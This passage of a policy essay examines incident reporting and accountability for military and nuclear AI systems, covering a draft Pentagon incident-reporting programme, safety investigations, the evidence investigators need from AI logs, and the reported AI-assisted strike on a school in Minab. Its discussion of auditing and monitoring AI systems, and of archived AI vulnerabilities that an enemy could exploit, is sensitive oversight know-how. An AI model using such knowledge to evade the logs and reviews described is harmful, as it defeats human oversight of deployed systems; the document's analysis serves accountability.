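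Reporting forms differ in how much detail they require about causes. The European Commission's draft form requires a likely cause first and the root cause in a final report. The Energy Department takes a similar approach. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks for detailed categories from the start, such as overreliance and human error. The European approach is better for a technician at the end of a shift, who knows that the model's instruction was wrong but cannot know why the model produced it.

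Analysis is the least developed part of incident reporting. Researchers have begun to trace failures of AI agents to their training, surroundings and mistakes in reasoning, and to look for patterns in public databases. Those databases depend heavily on news coverage and voluntary submissions, so they probably contain more reports of embarrassing chatbot answers than of faulty maintenance instructions. Sidhu and colleagues offer monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, but only as starting points.

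### Section 1501 of the House defence bill

Congress has considered a scheme for the Pentagon that would directly cover the filter mistake. Section 1501 of a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, covering systems from development and testing through to daily use. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the programme the first of its kind and described most of its details as vague.

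An event would count as an incident if an AI system did any of four things.

| What the AI system does | Example in the explosives workshop |
|---|---|
| Causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security | A technician follows the instruction and explosive dust escapes |
| Operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits | The adviser gives instructions for a machine it has no approval to cover |
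| Substantially worsens performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions | Its errors stop repairs for a week |
| Behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm | The technician catches the wrong instruction |

A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could, among other things, affect a mission or create a safety risk. Staff could therefore report a weakness before it caused an incident. For example, if the workshop discovered that a misspelt part number made the adviser skip safety steps, it could report the problem even if no technician had yet made that mistake on a job.

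The draft calls for "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline. By contrast, the next part of the same title sets a 30-day target for making new models available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. That part also requires a register of model versions, which would help people writing incident reports identify the version involved.

The defense secretary would choose the official who receives reports. The draft does not require this official to be independent of the offices that deploy AI. If the secretary chose the head of the Super Intelligence Office, the same person would be responsible for spreading AI quickly and for collecting reports of incidents and near misses.

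The official would sort reports by whether they need a response across the department, within one programme or at one site. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would need a written plan of correction and proof that any planned fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. For a programme-level problem, the official would coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate. The draft requires no particular response to a local problem. Because reports are sorted by how widely a problem reaches rather than how deadly it is, a fault that could blow up one workshop might count as local. Congress should therefore require proof of repair for any fault that could kill someone.

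Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could use a protected channel. If they reported in good faith, the Pentagon could not penalise them or their contracts "on the basis of that report alone". Under this wording, the Pentagon could still discipline a technician for the mistake that the report reveals. The wording also does not explicitly stop a contractor from firing its own employee for reporting, although existing law already protects contractor employees who disclose serious dangers to public safety.

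Congress would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrections. The report would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. A statute would also deny the Pentagon's waiver board authority over the programme.

Section 1501 had not become law by 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee released negotiated text of the defence act that day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had not resolved all their differences. Provisions in a subcommittee draft can be changed or dropped before a president signs the act. Even if Section 1501 passes unchanged, it would cover only the Pentagon, so the same mistake in the Energy Department's plutonium building would still fall under the older scheme.

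### Overload, secrecy and help to an enemy

About half a million people use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal nearly every day. If each reported one fault a year, the official would receive almost 1,400 reports a day. Reading them at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 30 people full time. Most of the faults would concern memos. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated monitors, whose alerts can overwhelm the people who check them.

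The amount of reporting should depend on what the AI can affect. An AI office assistant's errors could stay in a local log, with a monthly count sent to headquarters. If an AI adviser is used in an explosives workshop, the facility should report every dangerous instruction it gives, whether or not staff caught it. Repeated reports of the same fault could go into one file, as long as someone counts them.

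Secrecy is harder to reduce. A useful report on a targeting model might include the image, the location and the enemy equipment the model failed to recognise, all of which could be secret. If the report stays inside one special access programme, other units with the same model will not receive the warning. Reporters can often separate the warning from the secret details. A warning such as "version 4 misidentifies vehicles in snow, so do not use it there" can go to every unit with a suitable clearance, while the images stay inside the programme.

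That short warning would also be valuable to an enemy, who could wait for snow before attacking. A central archive increases the danger because one theft could reveal the weaknesses of hundreds of systems, many of which may share the same commercial model. AI faults can also take longer to repair than ordinary software faults, since retraining a model may not remove the problem and can create others. The Pentagon has good reason to restrict access to the archive, record who reads it and delay publication until units have a fix or have stopped using the system.

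These dangers justify limits on who can read a report, but they are a poor reason not to write one. An enemy may discover the weakness through its own tests or on the battlefield, and without reports the Pentagon's own units could still be unaware of it. The argument against reporting is even weaker for the adviser that omits the damper, because an enemy gains very little from knowing about that mistake, while a technician at the next base could be about to receive the same instruction.

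## Investigating accidents and deciding who answers for them

A department learns from an incident report that something went wrong, but rarely why. After a serious accident, the US armed forces usually run two inquiries. A safety investigation looks for the causes so that the service can prevent a repeat, and a legal investigation collects evidence for discipline, compensation and lawsuits. Different people conduct the two inquiries, and the safety investigators do not share everything they learn with the legal investigators.

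### Why one accident gets two inquiries

Suppose the army's armoured vehicle, with the target-recognition model on board, fires on a friendly truck during an exercise and kills the driver. The gunner had been on duty for ten hours and had stopped looking through the separate sight, but no instrument recorded this. If admitting it could lead to a court martial, a good lawyer would tell the gunner to stay silent, and the army would keep running ten-hour shifts because it wouldn't learn that the gunner had stopped using the sight.

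Safety privilege gives the gunner a reason to talk, because safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. The service may not use a statement made under that promise to punish anyone, to make anyone pay for the damage or to fight a lawsuit. The privilege also protects the investigators' own conclusions, so they can name a probable cause that they could not prove in court. It does not protect plain facts, so the legal investigators receive the maintenance records and the vehicle's data. They also interview the gunner again, without any promise of confidentiality, and a gunner they suspect of an offence may refuse to answer.

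A supplier's engineers can receive the same promise, which is useful when investigating AI accidents. An engineer might know that the training images included very few army trucks, and would probably be more willing to tell a safety board than a plaintiff's lawyer.

American courts have supported the privilege for decades. In 1963 an appeals court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements about a bomber crash, but not its mechanics' factual findings. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that freedom of information law does not require the release of such statements either. Because of the privilege, the truck driver's family may never read the fullest account of the death. Britain divides the work differently, with a military service inquiry that looks for causes without assigning blame and separate inquiries by the police and coroners.

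### What investigators need from an AI system

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, its settings and its standing instructions | Whether the approved version was running | The unit if it has a fixed copy, otherwise the supplier |
| Inputs, such as images and database records, with their dates | Whether the model made a mistake or received bad information | The agencies that collected the data |
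| Time-stamped logs | The order of events and any recent changes | Whoever runs the platform |
| What the operator saw | Whether a careful person could have noticed the error | Often nobody, unless the platform records the screen |
| Test results and known faults | Whether anyone already knew of the weakness | The supplier and the programme office |
| Approvals and waivers | Who accepted which risk | The department |
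| Orders, staffing and workload | How much time there was for each check | The command |

Memory is a poor substitute for recorded data. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

With the exact model and its inputs, investigators can rerun a case and change one thing at a time. If a targeting model wrongly recommends a building in 97 of 100 runs with a nine-year-old satellite image, but in only 3 of 100 with a recent one, the old image explains most of the error. If the model recommends the building just as often with the recent image, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. Investigators can also show the original screen to several trained operators under the original time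 limit. If all of them approve the target, punishing the operator who approved it in the war would be unfair and would probably not prevent similar accidents.

Asking a language model to explain its own recommendation is less useful, because the answer is new text that may sound convincing without describing what produced the original output.

Much of this evidence disappears quickly because units and suppliers keep updating their systems. After a death, the unit should copy the whole system before anyone changes it. The contract should already entitle the unit to the supplier's logs.

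### The school at Minab

The most serious public test of these arrangements began on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. This matches the local prosecutor's final count in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which lists 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers among the dead. Other counts differ; Iranian state media, for example, reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

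President Trump said in March that Iran had done it. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound. It appears to have had its own walls and entrances by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

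The officials described three failures:

- **Old intelligence.** US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019, but logged the remarks in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so they never reached the people who prepared the strike.
- **Old imagery.** The satellite pictures that staff used were also out of date.
- **Too much trust in Maven.** Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions. It is unclear why they thought it would. They fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

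Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes a fourth failure. It reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90% in recent years, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Few people remained who might have objected, and no member of these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

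### What the companies said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks the targets. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which he described targeting as a process. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, the work per strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Someone who spends 14 seconds on a target will not discover that a naval base has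 become a school, though other people may check the targets afterwards.

Maven also included Anthropic's model, Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude during the Iran strikes for purposes including "target identification". According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the school strike.

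| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people | Video, images and several casualty counts | Established, though the exact toll is uncertain |
| The United States fired them | Authenticated video, missile fragments, unnamed US officials | Almost certain, but Washington has not accepted responsibility |
| The site looked like a school by 2018 | Commercial satellite images | Established |
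| Targeting records still listed a military site | Officials who spoke to several news organisations | Reported, and consistent with the images |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | CNN's unnamed sources | Reported |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the unreleased review | Reported |
| Maven malfunctioned | None | Palantir denies it |
| Claude contributed to the strike | Only reports that Central Command used it in the campaign | Unknown |

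### How much AI had to do with it

Early accounts blamed people, and in March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the first speculation about AI. The later reports do not really contradict this, because relying too much on software is a human mistake. The database was wrong years before anyone loaded it into Maven, and a slower planning team might have chosen the same building.

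AI may still have made the mistake more likely. It sped up the work, which left less time to confirm each target, and some users apparently believed it was doing a check that nobody was doing. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures in targeting. This explanation fits the reported facts better than the view that AI caused the mistake on its own or the view that it played no part.

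The reports all rely on unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame a product, a rival office or their superiors. Palantir has an equally obvious interest in blaming the data. Publishing Maven's logs, or a careful summary of them, would settle some of the dispute over who or what was at fault.

The same technology might have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious records for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check is possible, but does not prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof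 of negligence because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs, and the military protects safety statements for much the same reason.

Torpey describes another episode, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Because the model itself was wrong, an investigator of that case would most need the chatbot's log, whereas at Minab the history of the database record may matter more.

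### The unpublished findings

An unnamed official told NPR that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation, but lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the investigation report in April to Central Command, the organisation under investigation.

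In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation of the strike, according to Newsday's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the administration, said Bloomberg had reported in October that Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

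Some of the delay may be justified. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But the delay also kept lessons from the people who needed them. Only a handful of officers could see what the interviewed service members had said, according to Cohen, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake. Safety privilege is supposed to prevent this by limiting punishment so that the service can share lessons quickly. None of these reports mentions a privileged safety investigation, and there may not have been one, because a missile that hits the building its crew aimed at is not normally a mishap.

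Nobody had ordered the usual intelligence review either. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said they had not started by early July. The US official replied that the independent investigation replaced this review and that the two could not run at once. One of the sources disagreed, and the armed forces' long experience of running two inquiries into the same accident supports that view.

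The sources suspected that leaders had another motive for avoiding a review of Minab. In 2025 the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. If the sources are right, investigators need protection from superiors at least as much as witnesses do.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result, not in whether a human or a machine decides. Outsiders have done some of that checking. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a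 criminal court applies, and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

### Nuclear contractors

At nuclear sites, American law separates paying the victims from punishing the company. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Energy Department indemnifies its nuclear contractors. If plutonium from a weapons laboratory contaminated a town, the government would pay the claims, up to a limit of more than $10 billion. The indemnity also covers suppliers, so the company that sold the ventilation adviser would not pay those claims either. Congress provided the indemnity so that companies would take on work that private insurers would not fully cover.

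Contractors that don't have to pay for accidents might become careless, so Congress added civil penalties in 1988. Part 820, which also governs exemptions, sets out the procedure. The department's enforcement office investigates and issues a preliminary notice of violation, often with a proposed fine, which the contractor can pay or contest. Fines can exceed $200,000 a day for each violation, but a contractor that finds, reports and fixes its own mistake can expect a lower fine. An employee who knowingly and wilfully breaks a nuclear safety rule can go to prison for up to two years if the violation causes a nuclear incident, or would have caused one if nobody had noticed it.

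A case from Hanford is typical in scale. In July 2007, workers were pumping radioactive waste out of an underground tank and ran the pump in reverse to clear a blockage. Waste backed up into a clean-water hose, which burst and spilled about 85 gallons (320 litres). In 2008 the US Department of Energy proposed a fine of $302,500 against the contractor, CH2M Hill Hanford Group.

The department can often hurt a contractor more by cutting its fee. In February 2014 a waste drum from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Following a written procedure, workers had soaked up liquid with organic cat litter, which reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. The department then paid the laboratory's operator only about $6 million of a possible $63 million for the year.

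Under these rules, the contractor would answer for the work even if an AI system had written the procedure or suggested reversing the pump. The law also allows fines against the contractor's suppliers. However, the software rules in Order 414.1F bind contractors only through their contracts. A contractor that ignored them would risk its fee, but could be fined only if it also broke a regulation such as Part 830. The department's own officials face no fine for approving a bad safety analysis.

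### Commanders and Accountable Officers

Military law can punish a commander for neglecting a duty, but mistakes in combat rarely lead to a trial. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. In August 2021 a strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The weak record on accountability therefore predates Maven's role in Iran.

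Under the law of war, commanders must answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. That rule is hard to apply to AI, because software cannot commit a crime. The duty to take feasible precautions before an attack, including checking that the target is military, is much easier to apply. A commander who had no reason to doubt a record may have made an honest mistake, but one who saw a warning that the record was years out of date and went ahead to save time has a much weaker defence. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings matter more to the commanders' responsibility than anything Maven did.

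Australia tries to establish who is responsible before an accident happens. Since September 2024, its civilian agencies have had to designate accountable officials for AI under a policy that exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. Defence's own policy assigns responsibility to Accountable Officers. The title will help an investigator only if records made before the accident show who held the post and which risks that person accepted. The officer also needs the power to withdraw the system.

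Naming an official works better if someone outside the department can bring a case. In 2009 an Australian court fined the Commonwealth A$210,100 after a 13-year-old army cadet with a peanut allergy died from eating a military ration. The fine only moved public money around, but the government had to answer in court. Britain's safety inspectors can't prosecute the Ministry of Defence, but they can issue a Crown censure, which formally records that they would have prosecuted a private employer.

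### Legal shields for the state and its suppliers

Victims of military accidents have little chance in American courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over wartime combat or harm suffered abroad. Both exceptions would bar claims by the families in Minab. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, service members cannot sue for injuries that arise from their service, so the family of the truck driver in the exercise could not sue the army either.

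Suing the supplier is not much easier. Relatives of people killed when the Vincennes shot down an airliner sued both the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both claims under the combat exception. A case against Palantir over Minab would meet the same obstacle.

Outside combat, suppliers have another defence, which comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter with a hatch that opened outwards. A supplier escapes liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. Officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, but if they order a model that "identifies vehicles accurately", it is hard to argue that they approved the behaviour that killed someone. AI suppliers may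 therefore find this defence harder to use, although courts have rarely had to decide the question. The duty to warn is useful for safety because it rewards suppliers for disclosing faults.

Secrecy can end a case before anyone reaches these questions. After a bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to produce it, and the Supreme Court accepted that refusal in 1953. The report became public about fifty years later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment. Judges should at least read a targeting model's logs before letting the government withhold them.

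### Anthropic and the power to set limits

A supplier can also try to prevent harm by restricting how customers use its product, as Anthropic did. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

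On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 27 February. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the strike on Minab. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

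The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk covered by that law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The ruling may make little practical difference to the Pentagon. Sankar said in October that the department had already replaced Anthropic's models without any operational impact.

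The Pentagon has a strong argument that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. But a usage limit can also reflect what the company knows about its model's weaknesses. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and did not settle who would answer if a model failed in a use its maker had tried to prohibit. A refusal like Anthropic's would at least make it hard for officials to claim later that nobody had objected.

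Replacing Claude also complicates the Minab inquiry. Palantir has changed Maven since February, and the Pentagon now uses other companies' models. An investigator who wants to rerun the system as it was on 28 February needs a preserved copy or help from Anthropic, which has been in court against the Pentagon for much of the year. Sankar also said that people who build applications choose among several models, so future logs will have to record which model produced each answer.

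NSPM-11 further reduces suppliers' control by requiring them to get the government's approval before they disable or materially modify a system. Suppose a supplier discovers during a war that its model often mistakes schools for barracks. It can warn the Pentagon but cannot disable the model without approval. After the warning, the official who keeps the model running should answer for the risk. Contracts should require the supplier to send such warnings in writing and a named official to reply within a day or so. Otherwise each side could later blame the other for doing nothing.

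### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers argue that AI creates a responsibility gap. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame the makers and users of machines that learn for what those machines do if they can neither predict nor control it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

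One reply is that a named official can accept the risk before anyone uses the system, as a British duty holder does. The official is then responsible even for mistakes they couldn't predict, because they chose to use an unpredictable system. Similarly, a person who keeps a tiger is responsible for an attack even if nobody could have said when it would happen.

Minab is a useful test, although most of the failures are only reported.

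| Reported failure | Who could have accepted the risk | Would a signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's remarks never reached the targeting database | The manager of the database | Probably, if each record had to show when someone last checked the site |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | The senior commander who approved the targets | Yes, because that person would have had to fix the problem or put a name to it |
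| Users thought Maven would catch stale records | The official who approved Maven for targeting | Only if somebody had identified this misunderstanding as a hazard |
| One person remained on Central Command's civilian harm team | The defense secretary | It would show who made the decision, but few people can hold a secretary to account |

Sparrow's problem barely arises here, because at every step someone could have acted differently, and no failure depended on a machine doing something nobody could foresee. Responsibility is hard to assign because, as in the Patriot shootings of 2003, many people contributed a little and each can point to someone else. Named acceptance is a good remedy because it gives one person the duty to ask whether the others have done their part.

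Making a named person answer for a safety case works less well when the document omits a danger or leaves it unresolved. The fire hazard that destroyed the Nimrod aircraft was still unresolved in a safety case that people treated as finished. The named person may also have no real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because the nearest human takes the blame for a system that others designed. A captain who must approve 1,000 targets in a day shouldn't bear the general's responsibility for setting that pace.

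Enforcement is the greater weakness. Even if every official in the table had signed, Central Command would still have held the report, the combat exception would have stopped the lawsuits, and the Pentagon would have decided whether to discipline anyone. A signature matters only if someone outside the chain of command can read it and act on it. Inspectors with security clearances or a congressional committee could do this without publishing the targets.

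Even when approvals are properly signed and rules are well enforced, an accident can happen for which nobody deserves blame. Suppose an AI agent in an automated laboratory runs two experiments, both within the approved range, and their fumes combine into a toxic gas that no chemist foresaw. The manager who approved the range relied on a competent analysis, so punishment would be unfair. The injured technician still needs compensation, and the state can pay it without finding anyone at fault. The Price-Anderson Act already allows compensation without a finding of fault for the worst nuclear accidents, in which defendants must give up the argument that they were not to blame. It still helps to have a named manager, because somebody has to narrow the approved range before the agent runs again.
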